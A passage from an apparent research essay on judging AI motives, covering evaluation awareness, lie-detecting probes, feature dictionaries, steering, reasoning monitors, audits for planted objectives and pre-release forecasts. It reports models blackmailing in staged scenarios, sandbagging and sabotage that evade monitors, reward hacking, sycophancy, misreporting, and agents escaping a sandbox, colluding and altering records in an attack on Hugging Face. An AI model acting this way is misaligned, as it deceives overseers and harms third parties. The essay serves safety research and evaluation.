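Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because Approval Reward gives an agent a reason to behave well in front of people, and it may well care what the testers think of it. It can do this without planning to deceive anyone, just as a babysitter may be more patient than usual when the parents are upstairs, without intending or noticing it. An agent that is proud of its honesty, one that wants to please whoever is watching and one that is waiting for a chance to deceive would all be honest in a sandbox. Repeating a test can't distinguish between motives that lead to the same behaviour throughout it.

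An agent may behave honestly because it is proud of its honesty or because it wants to please observers. Testers could try to tell which by putting it in the same dilemma twice, once with an observer and once apparently alone. Suppose a proud agent has a 90% chance of behaving equally well both times, while one that wants to please observers has a 30% chance. Finding no difference would then favour pride by a factor of three, and a tester who had thought the two motives equally likely would become 75% confident in pride.

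But the agent may suspect that it is being watched even when it sees no observer. Suppose an agent that wants to please suspects this in 80% of tests, and then behaves well whether or not an observer is visible. In the other 20%, it has a 30% chance of showing no difference, so its overall chance rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 86%. The chance for an agent motivated by pride is 90%. Finding no difference therefore now favours pride by a factor of only 0.9/0.86, or about 1.05, and raises confidence that pride is the motive from 50% to 51%. These numbers are invented, but they show how evaluation awareness can make a well-designed test almost worthless even when the agent doesn't misbehave.

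A test that sets approval against honesty might work better. Testers could surround the agent with simulated people who admire flattery and despise people who tell them the truth. An agent that mainly wanted their approval would learn to flatter them, so staying honest would be evidence against that motive, unless the agent had guessed that its real audience was outside the sandbox and preferred honesty. Testers could reduce that problem by testing early versions of the agent that are too simple to form the idea of a hidden audience. They would then have to show that the agent's motives stayed the same as it became more intelligent, which Byrnes's pessimist doubts.

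The tests could also change the agent, since it learns from everything that happens to it. If it often discovered that an apparently private moment had been a test, it might come to feel that somebody was always watching. That could keep it honest for a long time, much as belief in an all-seeing god does for some people, but its honesty would then depend on a belief it might one day find to be false. It might also learn that people in distress usually turn out to be simulated, and so get practice at not seeing a sufferer as a person, which is one of Byrnes's five ways to turn off sympathy.

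Anthropic asks its models to behave consistently whether or not they think they are being tested, and to act as if the consequences may be real. This would be a good habit for a social agent too. OpenAI's models mentioned a test in 4.6 to 23.5% of real cases, which suggests that an agent that cared less about people it thought were simulated would sometimes mistake real people for simulated ones and care less about them.

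## Inspecting what the agent has learned inside

An agent that is proud of its honesty and an agent that wants to please whoever is watching may behave identically in every test developers can run. But if their motives differ, something inside them must differ too, and developers can look for it. They can record every number in an artificial network while it works, copy the network, and change the copy to see what happens, which nobody can do with a human brain.

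Santos-Grueiro's theorem doesn't rule out telling motives apart by inspecting an agent's internals, because it covers only what an analyst can learn from a record of behaviour. If two agents give the same honest answers, but the idea "Hugh will be pleased" becomes active before each answer in only one of them, that difference is evidence about which motive each agent has.

Researchers have developed most methods for inspecting what a network has learned on language models. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. A concept often corresponds to a direction, which is a particular pattern that the network adds to these numbers when the concept is relevant. A brain-like AGI would have a different structure, but it would also store what it has learned about people as unlabelled patterns, so developers would need similar methods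 to find them.

### Probes

A probe is a small formula that reads one concept from a network's activity. To build a probe for lying, researchers record the activity during lies and during honest answers, then choose weights that make the following score high for lies and low for honesty:

*score = weight₁ × activity₁ + weight₂ × activity₂ + …*

Probes can detect things that the model's words don't reveal. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared probes with monitors that read what an agent writes. With false alarms held to 1%, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after misbehaviour began than Kimi K3, a large language model, did by reading the text. On one large model, a probe led by 25 to 28 percentage points.

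A probe can also score well overall but miss many cases when false alarms are kept rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for detecting falsified work that scored 0.979 on a common measure called AUROC, so it would score a randomly chosen record with falsification above one without it about 98% of the time. But when the alarm was set to go off on 2% of ordinary turns, the probe caught only 56.8% of the records with falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%.

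Those false alarms are counted per turn, while the detections are counted per record. If an honest agent takes 20 turns and the errors are independent, a 2% false alarm rate per turn gives a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. The probe also measured activity in one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it replayed the work of another, Gemini. It therefore detected signs of falsification that a second model could pick up from the record, which may differ from whatever led Gemini to falsify.

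A more basic worry is that a probe for lying may have learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as obedience, rather than truth itself. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on cases where the two were separated. In one test, a model was asked for 7 + 6 and told to put the answer in square brackets. The true answer came in round brackets, "(13)", and the false one in square brackets, "[11]", so a probe that had learned to detect obedience would classify 11 as true. A second test made the false answer the more likely one, and a third gave the model a character who privately believed something false. All eight earlier probes failed at least one test. A new probe, whose training examples included true answers that broke instructions, passed all three.

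A probe can learn the wrong thing, just as the agent did in the coin example. Suppose every honest answer in an AGI's early training also pleased Hugh. A probe trained on those answers might detect Hugh's approval, and it would then give flattery a high score for honesty. As with the coin, developers could prevent this only if they knew which two things to separate.

Detecting deception may also require several probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single probe for all deception raised AUROC by only 0.032 over earlier results. Picking the best probe for each kind of deception would have raised it by 0.108, but someone inspecting a new agent doesn't know which kind to expect.

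### Dictionaries of features

Probes find only what researchers thought to look for. A dictionary of features is a long list of patterns that covers whatever the network represents. To make one, researchers usually train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each snapshot of the first network's activity as a sum of a few entries from the list. They then name each entry by reading the passages that activate it most.

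Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic made a different kind of dictionary for *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. Its entries are the words and word fragments in the model's own vocabulary, so nobody has to name them. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in activity there affects the activity in the final layer, from which the model produces its words:

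*J = average of (change in final activity ÷ change in activity at this layer)*

They took the average over a thousand texts, and over the current and later positions in each text. This removes the peculiarities of individual texts and leaves what a pattern generally disposes the model to say, now or later. Applying *J* to a new snapshot gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to use, whether or not it ever uses them.

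In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a company's emails and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lists included "leverage", then "survival" and "threat", and also "fake" and "fictional".

The researchers call this part of the activity a workspace, after a theory that conscious thoughts are those the brain makes available to many of its processes at once. The workspace holds roughly 25 of these words at a time and accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. According to Anthropic, a model that can't use its workspace still converses normally but loses its more advanced reasoning. *J-Space*, an independent introduction to the method, describes reproducing a small example on an open model, but most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models.

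Much therefore happens outside the workspace, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that misbehaviour might too if the model has practised it enough. If an agent with Approval Reward imagined how it looked to others as often as Byrnes thinks people do, it would soon have practised this more than almost anything else, and a dictionary of things it was ready to say might miss the habit completely.

### Changing a representation

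A pattern can be active during a decision without influencing it. Researchers test for influence by changing the pattern and seeing whether the decision changes.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for patterns of activity inside Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions without naming the emotion. To get the pattern for each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The patterns seem to follow meaning and not just wording, because their strength changed when the researchers altered only the dose of a painkiller that a user said he had taken.

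They then added or subtracted these patterns while the model worked on programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as they moved from subtracting "desperate" to adding it. In one example with "desperate" added, the model cheated while its writing stayed calm and orderly, so the text gave a reader no hint of the cause. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that in a blackmail scenario, adding "desperate" and suppressing "calm" raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, and the opposite change reduced it to zero.

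Removing a pattern is a better test of what it does in ordinary use than adding one, because an added pattern may have a larger effect at the strength used than it normally does. Gurnee and colleagues removed words such as "fake", "fictional" and "test" from the workspace of Sonnet 4.5 in their own version of the blackmail scenario. The unaltered model blackmailed nobody in 180 runs, but with those words removed it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%).

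A tester who saw only the 180 clean runs would have put the upper bound on the rate of blackmail at about 1.7%. That bound was correct for a model that could recognise the scenario as artificial, but too low for one that couldn't. In most of the altered runs the model still refused, often because it considered blackmail wrong, which is partly reassuring. Removing nearly thirty words may also have damaged the model's judgement in other ways, so 7% may not be how often it would blackmail someone it believed to be real.

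### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can have another model read it for signs of misbehaviour. This is the easiest form of inspection because the reasoning is already in words. A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called this method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage that the monitors missed. OpenAI's fuller report describes the decrease in monitorability as substantial,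 as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitors. It found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol. So Astra may well be better behaved than Sol, but clean reasoning is weaker evidence of good behaviour in Astra. In an invented example, misbehaviour shows up in Sol's reasoning 80% of the time and in Astra's 50% of the time, and a well-behaved model's reasoning is always clean. Clean reasoning is then five times as likely from a well-behaved Sol as from a misbehaving one, but only twice as likely from a well-behaved Astra as from a misbehaving one.

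Design changes could make this worse. Astra uses a looped Transformer, a network that passes its activity through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the idea further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

A brain-like AGI might not write down its reasoning. Developers could train it to do so, but an agent with Approval Reward would care how its thoughts sounded to readers, and this could affect what it wrote.

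### Searching for a planted objective

Tests of these methods are most informative when somebody knows the right answer. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to believe that the programs that scored it in training had certain biases, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. The model learned to satisfy these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who had not been told about this then investigated the model. Three of them could examine the network and search its training data, and they discovered its objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not discover it.

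This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the teams gained from looking inside the network, because searching the training data also helped. Gurnee and colleagues later applied their dictionary to the same model. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top words even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23, and neither appeared in a version without the planted objective. But the researchers already knew which words to count, and a team that didn't might have overlooked "bias" in a list of 25.

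*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some models flatter the user, and others quietly favour Russia's interests. The researchers then trained every model not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model with various tools and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The researchers counted a success if any of the ten was right.

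With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the network, by having another model write the openings of many texts for the suspect model to continue. Tools that read or changed internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on models with stronger training against confession.

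One reason is that the investigator followed false leads. When the researchers pushed a model's activity towards honesty, it often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. In other cases, the tool produced the right clue but the investigator didn't use it. For example, when a dictionary of features pointed to programming competitions in a model that cheated on programming tests, the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

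One planted behaviour is close to the motive that worries Byrnes's pessimist. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Talking to the model rarely revealed this, and none of the internal tools helped. But when the researchers had the model write the *user's* side of conversations, it invented users from Anthropic. By following up this clue, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

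All 56 models had something wrong with them, so these success rates don't measure how often the investigator would accuse a sound model. The investigator also had to make ten guesses every time, whereas a real auditor must be able to conclude that nothing is wrong. Suppose an auditor as good as the best tool wrongly accused 5% of sound models. Finding nothing would then be about 2.3 times (0.95/0.42) as likely with a sound model as with a flawed one. For the hardest group of models, where the tools succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, it would be about 1.2 times as likely.

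Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief, narrow training changes a small part of a network in ways researchers can often recognise. An AGI's wish to please would develop over its whole life and might be spread through much of what it had learned.

### Understanding kindness and being kind

Finding a concept of kindness inside an AGI is hardly any evidence that the AGI is kind, because any agent that has to predict people needs that concept, whether it wants to help them or rob them. Con artists, for example, understand kindness very well.

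Sonnet 4.5, for example, uses the same emotion patterns for its own character, the user and people in stories. Goldenberg and Gross argue that these patterns are concepts of emotions, not emotions themselves. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and they see no comparable reorganisation in the model. This objection matters less for predicting behaviour than it might seem, because changing the patterns changed what the model did. A more serious limit, which Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge, is that the patterns mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. A learned social motivation is a lasting desire, so a reading taken at one moment can't establish that the model has one.

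Even a pattern that controls behaviour may not be the motive its name suggests. A user told Sonnet 4.5 that his paintings predicted disasters and that he was now afraid to paint them. Ordinarily, the model gently suggested that he was remembering the paintings that seemed to come true and forgetting the rest. Adding the "loving" pattern made it tell him that he had a profound gift, and subtracting the pattern made it reject his belief more bluntly. Designers who strengthened "loving" to make the agent more caring would have made it tell this frightened user what he seemed to want to hear.

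To show that concern for people governs an agent's choices, researchers would have to distinguish it from other motives that produce similar behaviour. They could put the agent in situations where the truth will upset Hugh, identify the ideas that become active before it answers, and remove them one at a time. If the agent stays honest when they remove "Hugh will be pleased" but starts to lie when they remove "that would be dishonest", pride in honesty is the better explanation. If removing either idea alone changes nothing, each may be enough to keep the agent honest, and the researchers would have to remove both together.

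Gurnee and colleagues have come closest to this kind of evidence. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted its work and asked it to reflect. It then behaved better even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its workspace. Removing those words largely undid the improvement, so a representation of honesty was influencing what the model did. But the training rewarded what the model said about its conduct when asked, so the result is consistent with either an agent that wants to be honest or one that wants to be able to give a good account of itself.

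### What partial inspection is worth

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes gives four reasons to doubt that inspection will solve the whole problem for brain-like AGI. Some of what an agent learns may be impossible to put into words, like the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charming. Inspectors would have millions of learned patterns to examine, and understanding even one might take careful work. The agent would keep learning, so the analysis would keep going out of date. And a company that kept pausing its AGI to examine it might lose to a more careless competitor.

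The number of patterns may be the easiest of these problems to deal with. The programmers of a brain-like AGI would write its reward function, so they could record every moment when it gave reward for sympathy or approval. If desires form as Byrnes describes, the programmers could focus on the ideas active just before those moments. This would miss desires with other origins, but it would give them a much shorter list to start from.

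Continual learning is harder to deal with because the pattern that meant "dishonest" last year might mean something slightly different now. Sofroniew and colleagues assumed that their patterns kept their meaning through the later stages of one model's training, and found some support for this, but years of independent life would change an agent far more. Developers would have to keep checking the probe on cases where they knew the answer, though they could run it while the agent worked and stop the agent only if an alarm went off. An agent's character can also shift without learning. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the usual helpful character of language models to one direction in their activity, and reports that certain ordinary conversations can move a model away from it.

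No method of inspection removes the pressure to compete, but one that needs few resources is easier for a company to keep using. OpenAI says that it monitors all of Astra's work with tools outside the company for signs of misalignment, and that this takes significant computing power. This is evidence that a leading company will devote computing power to some monitoring, but not that its rivals will.

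Byrnes favours inspection as one part of a plan, and even a poor inspection can help a lot when more behavioural tests would add nothing. In the invented example, the developers could get no more than 83% confident that their agent was honest and not a careful liar. Suppose an inspection raises an alarm for half of careful liars and for 5% of honest agents. The developers' confidence then rises to about 90% if there is no alarm and falls to 33% if there is one. A second inspection would help further if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but two probes trained on the same examples would probably miss many of the same liars.

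Developers who got an alarm would be tempted to retrain the agent until the alarm stopped. It would stop whether the training made the agent honest or taught it to lie in a way the probe can't detect. Sofroniew and colleagues similarly worry that training models not to show negative emotions might only teach them to conceal what is going on inside. For inspections to remain informative, developers would have to keep at least one probe out of training and use it only to decide whether to release the agent.

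## Forecasts and test results compared with behaviour after release

Developers who release a model because it did well in tests and inspections are in effect forecasting how it will behave. If they write the forecast down, they can later compare it with what the model does. A few such comparisons exist for released language models. None of these models had engineered social drives, so the comparisons are better evidence about how well people can forecast than about how a brain-like AGI would act.

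### Replaying a predecessor's conversations

The most thorough comparison covers three models that OpenAI released in ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with the model already in use, removed details that could identify users, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then wrote the next reply. Another model graded these replies for various kinds of misbehaviour, and the proportion showing each kind became the forecast. After release, the same model graded a sample of the new model's own conversations, and the researchers compared the resulting rates with the forecasts.

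Parents could try something similar with a new babysitter. They could show her a diary of the previous sitter's evenings, stop each entry where the boy asks for something, and ask her what she would do next.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. An earlier model, GPT-5, was only the baseline for comparison. The researchers made their final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release, because they had improved the method in the meantime, but they fixed those forecasts before looking at the results.

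They first tested whether the simulation could predict if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. When both methods applied and the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, while the challenging prompts did so 54% of the time.

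Those percentages represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses came from the test for extremism, which recorded no failures for any model and so couldn't predict the direction of change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 times out of 10. It is fair to count the three cases as misses, but the remaining difference of two in ten could easily be luck. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation predicted the direction of changes this large 84% of the time.

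The forecasts and the actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster could get a high correlation just by knowing which kinds of misbehaviour are common, because some are always far more common than others. In about 322 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 presented as true something its own reasoning had treated as untrue, while it gave unsafe help with self-harm in about 4. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

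Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this simple forecast, but it didn't. It scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was no better. To their credit, they found and corrected a copying error in one of GPT-5.2's rates that had favoured their own method.

The simulation was more useful where behaviour changed. Of the 11 kinds of behaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted eight better than a forecast based only on the old rate. For example, GPT-5.2 lied about its tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do so in 198, and the actual figure was 207. But developers don't know before a release which rates will change, so they can't know when to trust the simulation over the old rates.

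The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had searched for something. GPT-5.2 did this 11 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, especially in how they generated the replies. They estimate that the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the two settings had matched perfectly.

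Another forecasting error, on "emotional reliance", matters more for an agent with social motives. This category covers replies that manipulate users or encourage them to depend on the model in a harmful way. The simulation predicted a slight fall, from 12.6 to 10.6 per 100,000, but the rate rose to 32.1. The lazy forecast also failed to predict the rise.

### What a replay leaves out

Each simulated conversation stops after one reply, so the user never responds to the new model. If the new model is slightly more flattering than the old one, people may confide in it more, which gives it more chances to encourage them to depend on it. A replay can't show this, because the old model wrote all the earlier replies. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement, but they describe those experiments as preliminary.

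People may also use a new model differently. Once a model can run a business, people will ask it to, and those conversations will not resemble any earlier ones. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI was also changing its standing instructions to the models during those weeks. An agent that kept learning after release would itself change too.

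Replaying past conversations can also miss rare disasters. If a catastrophe happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about one chance in ten of including it. Aircraft engineers ran into the same problem with rare failures, and replaying ordinary conversations does not reduce the number of trials needed to detect them.

Replays have the clear advantage of looking real. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test. It identified at least 98.9% of the records from every ordinary test, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. In alignment tests, it also reasoned about how someone might be scoring or supervising it in 62 to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use. In replays, the rates at which GPT-5.2 classified records as tests, reasoned about scoring or supervision, and said it was being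 tested were all within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use.

Replays look real because they consist of requests that people have already made. If a model can't tell them from real use, it has no way to behave well only in replays. But few of those requests offered a model anything like power over a country, so replays rarely test how a model would respond to such an offer.

Replays are harder when a model uses tools, because its next step may depend on files and websites that have since changed. Giving an untested model access to the real files and websites could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For programming work inside OpenAI, the researchers had another model imitate the tools. At first, a judge comparing a real record with an imitation mistook the imitation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitator could also consult the original files and past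 replies from the tools, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The first brain-like AGI would have no predecessor whose conversations developers could replay, so they would have to use conversations from other systems. Williams and colleagues tested forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 of people talking to much older models. These forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent conversations. The result is encouraging, but both the old and new models were language models from OpenAI. An agent that had learned its motives in another way might respond quite differently to the same messages.

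### A model that people liked too much

Forecasts also go wrong when developers measure something that seems to indicate good behaviour but doesn't. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were then using in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the old version.

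OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before release. OpenAI tested the model's mathematics, programming, conversation and personality. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and delicate subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff talked to the model at length. Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and measured how often they clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, which version they preferred and how much they used it.

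The update generally did well in tests of behaviour, and trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its change of tone. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although the company's written standards discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' vague concerns and released the update.

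The users' ratings were a poor check because the update had been trained on ratings of the same kind. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training rewards, and believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) gives the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. Someone who has just been told that his plan to leave his job is brilliant may well click thumbs up, and nobody asks him again six months later, when he might rate the same answer differently.

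Good ratings can be evidence against a model. Suppose an update that is really better has a 60% chance of beating the old version with users, and one that only flatters them has an 80% chance. A developer who started with even odds between the two should be only 43% confident, after the update wins, that it is really better. Now suppose expert testers feel uneasy about 10% of good updates and 40% of flattering ones. If they feel uneasy about this update, and their unease doesn't depend on the ratings, the developer's confidence should fall to about 16%. With these invented numbers, the testers' unease is much stronger evidence than the users' ratings.

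OpenAI now says that it should have listened to the testers who felt uneasy about its April 2025 update, and that it will block a release over such concerns even if the measurements look good. But nobody has published how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If they feel uneasy about most updates, their unease in April 2025 was weak evidence of a problem.

Replaying old conversations might have caught the problem. Flattery shows up in single replies to ordinary messages, so the replay would probably have produced flattering answers, but someone would still have had to recognise them as a fault.

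GPT-4o learned from people's clicks, whereas an agent with Approval Reward would be rewarded by its own belief that someone thinks well of it. Byrnes's example of the agent that wants Hugh's approval suggests that the two could still behave the same way. User ratings would be just as bad a check on such an agent, because it would be good at winning people's approval.

### A break-in before any release

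The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their skill at attacking software. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI used only for internal research. This model did harm without being released, though developers usually think of release as the point when a model can start to do harm.

OpenAI had tested the sandbox and believed it would hold. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got out by combining faults that nobody knew about. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

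There had been signs for two months. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, although they were supposed to be working separately. Two weeks later, an agent reached the internet without permission. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. But the people who dealt with a security problem on 5 July did not realise that agents were exchanging messages, or what that might mean. They closed the gaps they knew of, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing several warnings and failing to act on them. So OpenAI held some of the evidence that would have improved its forecast, but the people making the decisions had not received it.

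Outside researchers had come closer to predicting the agents' behaviour. METR, a research organisation that assesses the dangers of advanced AI, had studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether such agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one.

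What happened in July was similar enough to make METR's warning look good, though it differed in that OpenAI had started the agents itself. It is hard to say how much credit METR deserves, because "plausibly" could mean a probability of 10% or of 60%, and METR would deserve far more if it meant 60%.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later investigated the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack quickly took part.

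The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week of 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the earlier signs or check OpenAI's account. The company could remove confidential information from their report, though they say they noted any important removal. Their findings about that week are therefore fairly strong, but the evidence about what OpenAI knew beforehand comes mainly from OpenAI.

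Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected something much smaller. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things she got wrong, even though the attack had already happened when she started work. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and that they were trying to get the answers to their test. She had not expected them to communicate so much, to try to alter the records of their own actions, or to help each other so readily.

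Her mistake about what the agents wanted is a real case of different motives fitting the same behaviour, in this case a break-in. In late July, Fortune (2026) also reported that the agents had been looking for answers. Wijk and colleagues, who could read more than a thousand full transcripts, concluded that most of the attacking agents wanted to learn how the test would be scored so that they could fool the scoring program. OpenAI adds that the attack gained them nothing, because the program never made the check they were trying to get around.

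The agents' dealings with one another are most relevant to social motives. Many risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and some pressed others to do the same. One agent hesitated because it had no permission to interfere with a real company's systems. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation, although the sender, unlike the man giving orders in Milgram's experiment, was not in charge. A few agents refused to join, and some tried to stop others from copying private data.

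OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work together. The agents' behaviour shows that helpfulness towards peers can be dangerous when the peers are doing something wrong, and that testing one agent at a time can miss this danger. It doesn't show what social drives like those in Byrnes's proposal would do, because nobody gave these agents such drives. Designers who gave an AGI a wish for approval would still need to know whose approval it would want when working among many copies of itself.

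OpenAI later built a test of how likely a model is to attack the systems around it during this kind of evaluation. The risk could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but it also means a result from one setting can be wrong by a factor of 100 in another. OpenAI only thought of the test after the July incident, so it could not have warned anyone beforehand.

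Anthropic's models had breached outside organisations during tests too. Yet in mid-August the company was still insisting that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A few weeks later it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from "very low" to "low", as a careful forecaster should after a surprise. But because neither estimate is a number, nobody can tell whether the change was large enough.

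### A release that did not happen

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

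NDTV Profit's *GPT-6.1 Astra* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on its predecessor in "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is finished. The improvement and the fault may be connected, since an agent that pushes past obstacles will sometimes push past one that somebody put there on purpose. In its account of the July attack, OpenAI also blames agents that would not give up on impossible tasks. A developer who had measured only how much work the model finished would have seen the improvement and missed the fault.

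In this case, the evidence reduced confidence early enough for OpenAI to act on it. OpenAI did so the day before its annual developer conference, when it had strong reason to want a new product. In April 2025, it had released a model despite its testers' doubts.

Failing a test is often more informative than passing it, so a failure can be a good reason to hold a model back even when a pass would be a poor reason to release it. Suppose a test catches 30% of badly motivated models and wrongly fails 5% of well-motivated ones. If a model is equally likely to be either before the test, failing leaves a 14% chance that it is well motivated, while passing raises that chance only to 58%.

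Nobody can check whether OpenAI was right about GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was not released. It might have caused serious harm, or users might have found it only a little annoying. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The original report did not name the evaluations, so outsiders can't judge how bad the results were.

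In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Its alignment results were mostly similar to those of GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. This resembles one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 from being released. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores are a bad sign, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. If he is right, the tests that led OpenAI to hold back a model in September might not reveal worse faults in a later one.

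### Which cases people hear about

The GPT-4o case and the attack on Hugging Face are well known because something went wrong and somebody noticed. They show that a model can do well in tests and then behave badly, and that a sandbox can pass its checks and still fail, but not how often either happens.

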